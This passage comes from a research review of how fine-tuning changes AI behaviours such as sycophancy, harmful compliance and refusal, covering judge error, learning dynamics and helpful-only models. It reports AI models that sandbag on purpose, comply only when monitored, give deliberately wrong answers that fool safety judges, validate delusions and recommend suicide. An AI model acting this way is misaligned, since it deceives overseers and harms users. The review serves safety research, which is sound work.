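*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. A judge that detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would report the rise in harmful compliance from 1% to 30% as a rise from 3.9% to 29.1%, cutting the gain in log-odds from 3.75 to 2.32. It would cut the gain for sycophancy only from 1.25 to 1.07. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also found that false positives matter most for rare behaviours. Judge error therefore makes fine-tuning towards an opposed behaviour look less effective than it was.

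Researchers who know s and f can reverse the error:

true rate = (judged rate − f) / (s − f)

This correction is unreliable at low rates. If the researchers in the example used 4% for f instead of 3%, they would calculate a starting rate slightly below zero. To estimate f to within one percentage point, they would need people to label about 1,100 replies that do not show the behaviour. A judged rate of 0% is also unreliable, because the judge may be missing the behaviour altogether. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined a judge that missed most of the known failures of a commercial system, concludes that a judged rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels.

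The judge's error can also change between the original model and the fine-tuned one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the quality of judges as s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the same error rates, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fine-tuning could cause the same problem if, for example, it made sycophancy more blatant and so easier to detect. People should therefore label replies from both the original and the fine-tuned model.

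The definition of the behaviour matters at least as much as the judge's accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues scored the same 547,156 answers using a broad and a strict definition of unsafe advice. Under the broad definition 25.4% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 4.3% under the strict one, a difference of 2.0 in log-odds. The definition also changed the measured effect of training. On medical questions, models trained on bad medical advice gave more unsafe answers than models trained on good advice, by 46 to 98 percentage points under the broad definition and 0 to 18 under the strict one.

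The starting rate also depends on the test. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy and found that 33.8% of the answers were not sycophantic, ranging from 11% to 49% across models. In a related experiment, the rate of non-sycophantic answers was 19.6 percentage points higher when models answered the same questions in their own words. The two formats were also scored differently, so the gap reflects both the format and the scoring. A study that used one format before fine-tuning and the other afterwards could report a 20-point change in a model that had not changed.

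A text search is enough to detect mentions of goblins but works much less well for refusals. Gringras found that a keyword classifier would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

### Drift from any fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a behaviour even when the training data are unrelated to it. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, measured this drift while studying how preferences for animals pass from a teacher model to a student. They used a system prompt to give the teacher a preference for one animal, had it continue sequences of numbers or solve arithmetic problems, and removed any output that mentioned the animal. They then fine-tuned a student on the remaining outputs and, for comparison, fine-tuned control students on outputs from a teacher with no special preference.

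During training, the researchers asked each student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and measured the probability that its answer would begin with a given animal's name. These probabilities drifted in the controls as well. Some rose, some fell, and some spiked before returning to their starting level. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more. The correlation between an animal's initial probability and the standard deviation of its probability over training was 0.83 for the arithmetic data (40 cases) and 0.87 for the number sequences (60 cases). Sampling noise cannot explain the drift, because the researchers calculated the probabilities exactly instead of sampling answers.

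The fluctuations were small. In the arithmetic experiments, the standard deviation rose by 0.074 for each unit of initial probability, so an animal that started at 40% would fluctuate by about 3 points more than one that started near zero. With number sequences, the difference would be about half a point.

The pattern may also arise partly because the rates are compared as probabilities. A drift of 0.1 in log-odds moves a rate of 40% by 2.4 percentage points but a rate of 0.1% by only 0.01 points, so common preferences would fluctuate more in probability even if every preference drifted equally in log-odds. The result still shows that a comparison with the untouched model is less reliable for a behaviour with a substantial starting rate than for a marker that starts near zero. It does not show that existing dispositions are less stable in any deeper sense, and it covers only animal preferences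 in models with up to eight billion parameters.

As a remedy, Yanagisawa and colleagues recommend also comparing the trained model with the control. Suppose that sycophancy rises from 40% to 70% after training on sycophantic answers, but also rises to 47% in the control, which is trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The sycophantic content then accounts for 23 of the 30 points, or 0.97 of the 1.25 in log-odds. Researchers should measure both models throughout training, because a measurement at the end alone can miss a temporary spike.

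A suitable control is harder to build for a realistic behaviour than for a marker. Ordinary answers rarely mention goblins, so they make a good control for a goblin marker. But when a user states a false opinion, every answer either goes along with it or does not, and a control set of only honest corrections would train the model against sycophancy. The control can instead use answers sampled from the original model, which show the behaviour at its existing rate, or prompts on which the behaviour cannot occur.

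### Separating sycophancy from a habit of saying yes

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to say yes to anything. A test that counts how often the model agrees with false claims would record this as sycophancy. Madl therefore subtracts the change in agreement on true claims:

sycophancy score = change in agreement on false claims − change in agreement on true claims

The score measures agreement in log-probabilities, which work much like log-odds. Suppose a model agrees with 20% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and fine-tuning adds 1 to the log-odds of a "yes" in both cases. The rates rise to about 40% and 96%. The score is the increase for false claims minus the increase for true ones, so it is 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be for a general drift towards "yes". In percentage points it would be 20 − 6 = 14, and the drift would be mistaken for sycophancy.

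Suppose agreement rises from 20% to 60% on false claims and from 90% to 95% on true ones. The gains in log-odds are 1.79 and 0.75, and the score is the difference, 1.04. If we tested only false claims, we would attribute the whole 1.79 to sycophancy.

The subtraction can also remove too much. If a model becomes more willing to agree with true and false claims by the same amount, it scores zero, although many people would call that sycophancy. To check for this, Madl also measures how likely the model is to use words of agreement when answering neutral questions that contain no claim. If that probability stays low while agreement with claims rises, the model is responding to the claims rather than just saying yes to everything.

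Madl fine-tuned a teacher model to agree with users' claims, then trained students on its outputs. In one version, the students were not trained on words that directly expressed agreement or correction. They acquired 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and their probability of using agreement words on neutral questions was 0.06. Students trained on the full outputs acquired 77%, but their probability on neutral questions was 0.96, which suggests that much of the apparently stronger result was a habit of saying yes.

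The method worked less well for the opposite behaviour, disagreeing with users whatever the facts. Madl also trained models to do this, and had a judge decide whether each reply agreed with the user's claim. A control student that had learned only to be non-committal scored 86–103% as contrarian as the contrarian teacher, because it too failed to endorse true claims. Only the control showed that the judge could not distinguish disagreement from a refusal to take sides.

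### What a study should report

A study that compares fine-tuning across behaviours with different starting rates should report:

- the number of cases and prompts before and after training, from the same test in the same format;
- the gain in percentage points and on at least one of the other scales, with a lower bound if the starting count was zero;
- the same measurements for a control fine-tune, at several points during training;
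- the judge's error rates on human-labelled replies from both the original and the fine-tuned model;
- for spread, the uptake in each run and the starting rate on the untrained subjects or system prompts;
- for sycophancy, agreement with true claims and on prompts that contain no claim.

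## Does the starting rate decide how fast a behaviour is learned?

In theory, a behaviour's starting rate has a modest effect on how fast it is learned under supervised fine-tuning and an enormous effect under reinforcement learning, as a short calculation shows. Experiments mostly agree, but in some of them the behaviour that started out less common overtook the more common one, so the starting rate is not the only factor.

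### A model with one adjustable number

Suppose that a language model either shows a behaviour or does not, and that training can adjust only one number, z, the log-odds of the behaviour. The rate is then

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour raises ln p, whose slope with respect to z is 1 − p. This is the two-option case of a rule in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026): the gradient equals the model's probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. Reinforcement learning that pays a reward of 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise raises the average reward. That average is p itself, and its slope is p(1 − p). If t is the amount of training (the number of steps times their size), then

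supervised fine-tuning: dz/dt = 1 − p

reinforcement learning: dz/dt = p(1 − p)

The extra factor of p appears because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own replies, and only a share p of them show the behaviour. Conversely, *GFT* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as equivalent to reinforcement learning that rewards only the demonstrated answer and multiplies each success by 1/p to make up for its rarity.

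Solving the two equations gives the training needed to reach 50%. With o for the starting odds, p/(1 − p), it is

supervised fine-tuning: 1 − o − ln o

reinforcement learning: 1/o − o − 2 ln o

| Starting rate | Supervised, to 50% | Reinforcement, to 50% | Supervised, to 90% | Reinforcement, to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007% | 10.6 | 14,300 | 20.8 | 14,300 |
| 0.3% | 6.8 | 344 | 17.0 | 357 |
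| 1% | 5.6 | 108 | 15.8 | 121 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

A behaviour that starts at a rate of 1% needs about 8 times as much supervised fine-tuning to reach 50% as one that starts at 40%, and 66 times as much reinforcement learning. To reach 90%, it needs only 1.4 times as much supervised fine-tuning, because most of the training is spent on the last part of the increase, which every behaviour has to go through. These amounts of training can't be used to compare how much compute the two methods need, because each reinforcement learning step also requires sampling and scoring replies.

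Prior pressure is also measured in log-odds, so it can be used directly in this calculation. If post-training lowered the log-odds of an already rare behaviour by 3, supervised fine-tuning would need about 3 more units to reach 50%, while reinforcement learning would need about 20 times as many units as before.

In this calculation, reinforcement learning from a starting rate of 1% takes about 95 of the 108 units to reach 10%. A researcher who stopped at 90 units might wrongly conclude that the model could not learn the behaviour.

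### Neutral does not mean easy

Post-training does not oppose a neutral marker, but reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never produces it. Madl measured the 0.007% in the table for a word such as "seven" before training. At that rate, a run that sampled 10,000 replies would have about an even chance of never producing the word, in which case the model would learn nothing. An opposed behaviour that the model still produces 1% of the time is much easier to reinforce.

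GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, only partly solves this. It samples a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. With very large groups, the division would change the speed of learning from p(1 − p) to its square root, and the climb from 1% to 50% would take about 20 units instead of 108. But real groups are small, and at a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no example of the behaviour and so contribute no signal. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's expected signal shrinks in proportion to the success rate as successes become rare. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that the updates also become noisier, because the comparison often relies on a single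 successful reply.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested a starting rate of zero on a graph search task. They tried methods that give partial credit, encourage diverse answers or assign credit more precisely, but none of them got the model to start learning. It started learning when they added easier problems to the training set, with no change to the algorithm. For a marker word, an equivalent would be to begin with prompts on which the model already uses the word sometimes.

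### What the calculation leaves out

A real language model has billions of weights, and the same weights affect many prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an approximation for how one training step on prompt x changes the log-probabilities of answers to another prompt, x′:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the step size and G is the gradient at the trained example, which is where the 1 − p above comes from. K measures how much the two prompts depend on the same weights, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. The one-parameter model has no K. Gains in a favoured behaviour might spread across prompts because post-training already ties the prompts together, and an opposed behaviour might be harder to learn for the same reason.

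How fast a behaviour is learned also depends on how probability is spread over the competing answers. A marker such as "goblin" competes with thousands of other words, whereas harmful compliance may compete with a single stock refusal that holds nearly all the probability. Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of the demonstrated token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and lowers each competitor's score in proportion to the competitor's own probability. The log-odds of the demonstrated token therefore rise at a rate of 2(1 − p) against a single dominant refusal, but only about 1 − p against many small competitors. At equal starting rates, harmful compliance would be learned up to twice as fast as the marker, contrary to the simple prediction that it would be learned more slowly. This holds only if training can change each score independently, which shared weights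 prevent.

Training a model against one reply can strengthen a different unwanted reply that the model already favours. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer moves probability mainly to the most likely answer. The effect grows as the rejected answer becomes rarer. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning. Suppose researchers use preference pairs to teach harmful compliance, and the rejected reply in each pair is an oddly worded refusal. Training against that refusal could then strengthen the model's usual refusal.

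Answers also contain many tokens, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on each one separately. When a model complies with a harmful request, only the first word or two may be improbable, with the rest likely to follow. Fine-tuning would then have little to change, which may help explain why it can remove refusals so quickly. A deceptive answer could be improbable at many points, including the facts it misstates, and would then take longer to learn even if the model initially gave both kinds of answer equally often.

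### What reinforcement learning amplifies

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) published the closest match to this calculation in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They proved that the gradient for a prompt approaches zero as the standard deviation of its reward does, even when the average reward is low. In a simplified linear model, the training time for reinforcement learning grows at least as fast as 1/variance, while the time for supervised fine-tuning grows only as the logarithm of 1/(standard deviation). For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), so at a rate of 1%, 1/variance is 101, close to the 108 units above.

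They also checked that the difficulty isn't only a failure to sample rare answers. They trained small classifiers to give several labels to each example with equal probability, then fine-tuned them to give a single label, which for some examples was not one of the original labels. With so few labels, they could compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward on all examples, but reinforcement learning did so only on those whose target label was one of the originals.

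On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Higher learning rates did not help. A supervised phase with 40% of the steps and 1% of the inputs was enough to reach 96% of the reward that the full phase allowed. The language models were small and are now old, but the benefit of starting with supervised fine-tuning agrees with the calculation. Raising a marker from 0.007% to 1% by supervised fine-tuning takes 5 units, and reinforcement learning then takes 108 more to reach 50%. Without the supervised phase, reinforcement learning takes 14,300 units.

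If a model has several ways to earn the reward, its starting probabilities should also influence which one it adopts. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the successful policy closest to the original model. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model can represent any policy, the closest one is the original with every unrewarded reply removed, so the remaining replies keep their relative odds. Supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from the original model, because the replies it trains on come from elsewhere. In an experiment on science questions, supervised training on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so the difference came from the source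 of the replies.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tracked competing behaviours during training. They pretrained small models from scratch on mathematics datasets with recognisable answer formats, then rewarded only correct answers. The formats resemble neutral markers, except that some produce more correct answers than others. One format usually took over within the first pass through the training problems, but it was not always the one that was most common at the start. In one model, a format that started at 28% displaced one that started at 62%.

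A small extension of the one-parameter model can account for this. If format i has share qᵢ and accuracy aᵢ, and ā is the average accuracy over all formats, then

dzᵢ/dt = qᵢ(aᵢ − ā)

A format becomes more common only if it is more accurate than average, and the speed of its growth depends on its share. Yet when the researchers doubled the amount of one dataset in pretraining, that dataset's format won, even though a competing format was more accurate at the start and the initial shares were similar to those before the doubling. Neither the starting rates nor the starting accuracies predicted that outcome. Larger models trained on the same data also settled on a different format from smaller ones.

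The mix of training problems can matter more than the starting rate. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to use the reasoning style that suited each type of problem. The final share of each style followed the share of problems it suited, whether the split was 50–50, 75–25 or 90–10.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce anything the original model lacked. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises evidence that it mostly makes rare successes reliable, since base models given enough attempts often solve as many problems as their reinforced versions. In the controlled study *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), however, models built new strategies by compressing short chains of basic steps. A control model that had seen the basic steps about as often in pretraining as a successful model, but less often in chains, did not develop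 the strategies in the same way. An overall rate therefore doesn't always show whether a behaviour can be learned.

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the rate of a realistic behaviour, complying only when monitored, from 1–18% to 43–95% across three environments. The environment with the highest starting rate had the lowest final rate.

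### Changing the starting rate with a prompt

Sycophancy and a marker differ both in starting rate and as behaviours, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rate. Inoculation prompting comes closer to changing only the rate. Researchers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during supervised fine-tuning, then leave it out when they test the model. If the instruction raises the behaviour's rate, p, from 1% to 90%, the factor 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.10, so the model should learn much less from each example.

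Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested many such instructions in *Inoculation Prompting*. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually left less of it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.57 for reward hacking in Mixtral, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a false cue in restaurant reviews. The fifth case used a base model that did not follow instructions. No prompt made it reward hack before training, so no correlation could be calculated.

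The exceptions show that the starting rate is not the only factor. Three instructions produced a lot of sycophancy before training but protected poorly against learning it. Replacing "behave" with "respond" in an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct made the protection much weaker. An example of reward hacking in the prompt protected well even though it had not raised the starting rate. The model may also learn to connect the behaviour with the instruction, which would reduce the behaviour at test time even if the gradients were just as large.

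A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used traits closer to neutral markers, such as answering in Spanish or in capital letters. Only instructions that described the trait worked. Inoculating against Spanish also changed how much the models learned to use capitals, and the researchers could not explain why. The one-parameter model cannot account for this effect because it treats each behaviour separately.

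### Six training objectives on the same task

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives on harmless tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity:

- ordinary supervised fine-tuning;
- DPO;
- conditional fine-tuning, which adds a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe" to the prompt;
- inoculation prompting;
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised objective;
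- supervised training with a penalty for departing from the original model (KL regularisation).

After training on 25,000–50,000 tokens, the models were about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. By 200,000–400,000 tokens, their vulnerability differed by training method. It rose fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and was lowest at the end under ORPO. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B trained with ORPO complied with 8.7% of the attacks and solved 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, it complied with 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

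Changes in character came later, at 400,000–800,000 tokens, when models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting gave more answers typical of narcissism, manipulativeness or psychopathy. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no significant change. A short experiment could therefore miss an effect of the training objective on safety that a longer one would show.

The ranking is less certain than this account suggests. Averaged over all training lengths on the mathematics task, attacks succeeded most often against the KL-regularised model (11.5%), while supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest rate (8.5%). The training data also differed slightly, because DPO and ORPO also used unsafe answers as examples to reject, which could explain part of ORPO's advantage. None of the six objectives was reinforcement learning on the model's own replies, so the study does not test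 the contrast between 1 − p and p(1 − p). It measured a side effect of harmless training, so its curves do not show how fast a model learns harmful compliance from examples of it.

### The missing learning curves

None of these studies plots a neutral marker, sycophancy and harmful compliance against the number of training steps or examples in the same model. Mukherjee and colleagues come close for two realistic behaviours. They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice, and for one model they varied the training set from 2,048 to 6,144 examples and the training from one to three passes. But they had no neutral marker, and they plotted the rate on one subject against the rate on another instead of against the amount of training.

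Step-by-step training curves do exist for reasoning patterns. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a style of answer marked by the word "Wait" vanished between steps 20 and 40. But that model was losing a habit while being rewarded for correct answers, which is weak evidence of how quickly a model would acquire a marker.

The missing test is to train a marker and harmful compliance from the same starting rate, say 0.3%, and measure the log-odds often. A light supervised phase could raise the marker to that rate, and both behaviours should have the same number of training examples, of similar length. The calculation gives 6.8 units of training time for both under supervised fine-tuning and 344 for both under reinforcement learning. If harmful compliance took much longer than the marker, shared weights or the number of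 unlikely tokens in each answer could be the reason.

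## How fully do models take up harmful compliance and deception?

Modest fine-tuning removes most of an assistant's refusals of harmful requests, even though developers put a great deal of training into them, which should make harmful compliance one of the hardest behaviours to add. The disposition to refuse often survives in other forms. For example, a model may help with a crime and then, when the user asks about it, say it should have refused. How fully models take up deception is harder to judge, because many assistants already lie under pressure and few experiments have trained a model to deceive directly.

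### How easily refusals give way

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the answers that scored 5. They also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

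| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 1.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | 7.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 4.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 3.1 |

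Llama's starting rates are based on one or two answers, so its gains in log-odds are rough estimates. But harmful compliance reached 80–92%, so uptake of a neutral marker could not have been much higher. This counts against the simple prediction that behaviours opposed by earlier training end up with much lower uptake.

Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training changes a model relatively superficially. That would fit the earlier point about tokens, because fine-tuning has little to change if only the first word or two of a compliant answer is improbable. Another possible reason is that post-training discourages harmful compliance but strongly encourages following instructions in general. Refusal is then an exception to a broader disposition, and fine-tuning only has to remove it. Another of their results supports this. When they trained the models on examples that encouraged obedience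 but contained nothing harmful, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama.

Judges can overstate how much a model helps with harmful requests. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that some models answer such requests with instructions that look dangerous but are deliberately wrong, and these answers fooled every tested judge that read only the output. How often fine-tuned models do this is unknown, so a 90% compliance rate is best read as the share of requests the model appears to fulfil.

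### What helpful-only models keep of the old disposition

The most detailed study of what remains after refusals have gone is *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes. They began with five existing models that developers had altered to comply with all requests:

- helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5;
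- Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B;
- an "abliterated" Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in which someone had suppressed refusal by editing the model instead of retraining it.

Most of these models complied with almost every harmful request in StrongREJECT, a standard test. But the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused often, and Opus 4.5 refused occasionally.

When the user questioned a harmful answer in the next turn, Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret and disavowed what they had written. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not learned the helpful-only behaviour very deeply.

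Political censorship is a clearer case of an old disposition persisting after refusals are removed. Qwen's developers trained it not to discuss subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. According to figures one of the researchers gave later, the original Qwen3.5 model refused 21% of questions on these subjects and gave answers favouring the party to another 72.5%. The abliterated version refused none but gave answers favouring the party to 96.5%. Removing the refusals changed the form of the censorship but left its extent about the same, so a test that counted only refusals would not have detected the censorship that remained.

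### Where the training went too far

Most of the same helpful-only models also failed in the opposite direction, helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could obey other system prompts. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning merely removes an exception to following instructions, because a model that simply followed instructions would refuse when told to. These models seem to have acquired a separate tendency to comply with harmful requests, or to have lost the ability to refuse them.

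Four of the five models, all except Sonnet 4.5, also supported and validated users who expressed delusions. The researchers suggest that training a model not to refuse can generalise to never questioning what the user says, however absurd. If so, fine-tuning a model towards behaviour that post-training discourages can also strengthen sycophancy, which post-training sometimes already encourages.

Researchers gave the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Opus 4.5 easy arithmetic, along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in the system prompt. The helpful-only version deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged, much more often. Part of this difference may come from how each version interpreted the situation. The ordinary version often dismissed the set-up as a test, while the helpful-only version reasoned that the goal mattered more than accuracy. The other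 helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

The developers of these five models have not published their training methods, so the failures could have many causes. The researchers therefore trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to comply with harmful requests, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They call this anti-refusal training, and included mathematics problems in it to preserve the models' general abilities.

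It reproduced most of the pattern. The models complied with harmful requests, including ones in Chinese, although all the training was in English. When asked about their harmful answers, they very often expressed regret. They were sycophantic and tended to help despite system prompt instructions to refuse. Some emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour outside the trained subject) also appeared and generally grew as training went on. The Qwen models became less censored.

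### Was it the harmful data?

As a control, the researchers repeated the supervised stage with the same amount of harmless data in place of the compliance data. Harmful compliance stayed low, and they saw no egregious misalignment, so the mere act of fine-tuning was not enough to remove refusals from these models. The control covers only the supervised stage, so it does not show what reinforcement learning on harmless tasks would have done.

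This seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly raised the rate of harmful answers to 12–32%. Training settings may explain part of the difference. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) cut unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% by choosing better settings, though it counted them by matching keywords, which can misclassify refusals.

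*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested whether harmless examples make a model less safe only when they move its weights in a direction that conflicts with its safety training. After training on 100 randomly chosen harmless examples, attacks on one model succeeded 83% of the time. With the 100 examples that conflicted least, they still succeeded 54% of the time. Conflict with safety training made the damage worse, but general drift in the weights was enough to cause much of it.

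Fine-tuning on harmless data thus weakens refusals by different amounts, depending on the model and the settings. In Qi and colleagues' experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, ordinary data raised the log-odds of a harmful response by about 2, while harmful data raised them by 6.4, so the weakening that comes with ordinary fine-tuning cannot account for most of the harmful data's effect. This comparison is only approximate, because the harmful dataset was far smaller than the ordinary ones, Alpaca and Dolly.

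### What does regret show?

Readers of the helpful-only study disagreed about what a model's regret after complying shows. One commenter took it as evidence that refusal is a surface-level response. One of the researchers replied that it shows the opposite, because the model drops its new habit of complying when questioned and returns to its old values. The two then agreed that refusal may be shallow while a model's sense of ethics may be deeper.

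Uptake depends on the kind of prompt. Anti-refusal training covers harmful requests, and models take up the new behaviour almost completely on those. The training data offered no new answer to questions such as "Was that the right thing to do?", so the model still answers them as the Assistant persona from earlier training. The old disposition may have persisted because the training never affected it, not because it resisted the training.

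Regret could also be a way of giving in to the user. Yao and colleagues found that released models often drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects, and a question about a harmful answer can sound like an objection. If this were the whole explanation, a model would also disavow harmless answers when questioned in the same tone. Regret in the text is also not good evidence of distress inside the model, since measurements of the Qwen models' activations, covered in a later section, showed little sign of strong negative emotion while they answered harmful requests.

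### Starting from a base model

Post-training does not seem to be the only source of a model's resistance to harmful compliance. In the helpful-only study, researchers tested this by training open base models only on harmless mathematics conversations. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests, even though none of the training examples contained a refusal.

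*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that three base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. If every non-refusal counts as compliance, post-training lowered compliance from 52% to 10%, a prior pressure of about −2.3. Much of the tendency to refuse harmful requests was therefore present before post-training.

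It is uncertain why base models refuse requests. Recent pretraining data often contain text written by chatbots, and developers filter the data for safety, so a modern base model may have learned refusals from other assistants. This cannot be the only cause, because LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predate ChatGPT, still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and it sometimes claimed not to understand. In a comment, one of the researchers added that Pythia 12B, another older model, refused 13% of the requests under a plain prompt and 100% under one that introduced it as a helpful and polite assistant. A model trained only to predict text may predict that such a character would refuse.

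Anti-refusal training often produced more emergent misalignment in base models than in a model that already had safety training. One possible reason is that a safety-trained model has a settled character, most of which survives when it stops refusing, whereas in a base model the examples of harmful compliance help determine the assistant's character. Similarly, when OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for giving wrong information or insecure code, the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version. This evidence suggests that earlier safety training does little to limit how fully a model learns harmful compliance, but does limit the misalignment that comes with it.

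A helpful-only model may also react differently to harmless data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, and that fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made it do so more often. The harmless controls in the helpful-only study started from safety-trained models, so they do not rule out this effect.

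### Replacing the character as well as the refusals

If the old disposition survives because training never addressed it, training against it should leave less of it behind. The helpful-only researchers tried such training with a method adapted from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025).

Maiya and colleagues first write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing a character. A teacher model answers prompts in that character, and DPO trains the student model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The student then writes about itself and converses with itself, and supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 of these texts reinforces the character. The researchers gave three models 11 characters, including a sycophant and a saboteur that hides bad intentions behind helpful advice.

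The researchers tested how far each new character had replaced the old one by repeatedly offering a model two traits out of about 150, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and having a judge identify which one it adopted. They used these choices to rank the traits for each model. Training on the same characters raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, removing much of the difference that earlier training had made to their preferences.

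The helpful-only study tested two ways of teaching models a constitution that described a helpful-only assistant. In one, the researchers added conversations about the constitution to the anti-refusal training. In the other, they also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution. Compared with anti-refusal training alone, both methods reduced emergent misalignment, regret, and compliance when a system prompt called for refusal. Censorship also fell in the Qwen models. The models still complied with harmful requests by default.

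When training included the synthetic documents, the models very rarely expressed regret and instead denied having feelings or ethical qualms. In its written reasoning, the version of Haiku trained only on conversations often cited the constitution or wrote that there was no reason to refuse. The version also trained on the documents simply did the task and almost never mentioned the constitution.

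Several problems remained:

- The models still often validated delusions, although the training included material meant to prevent this.
- The versions trained on synthetic documents sandbagged more than the other models, sometimes for a goal that they had invented.
- The helpful-only models were less warm. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, many answered the question without acknowledging the loss.
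- Asked whether their training had made them harmless or helpful-only, the models often described themselves as harmless. Haiku sometimes said that it tried to refuse harmful requests, but attributed this to its developer's instructions instead of its own values.
- Without written reasoning, the models showed more misalignment.

The researchers also had to specify behaviours such as obeying a system prompt that calls for refusal, because the models did not infer them from the general idea of a helpful-only assistant. The fall in regret is therefore weaker evidence of a deep change than it appears. The models had been trained to talk about their own character, so they may have learned new answers to questions about regret, just as anti-refusal training taught them new answers to harmful requests. They still described themselves as harmless, which suggests that parts of the old self-description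 survived this training.

### How often do assistants already deceive?

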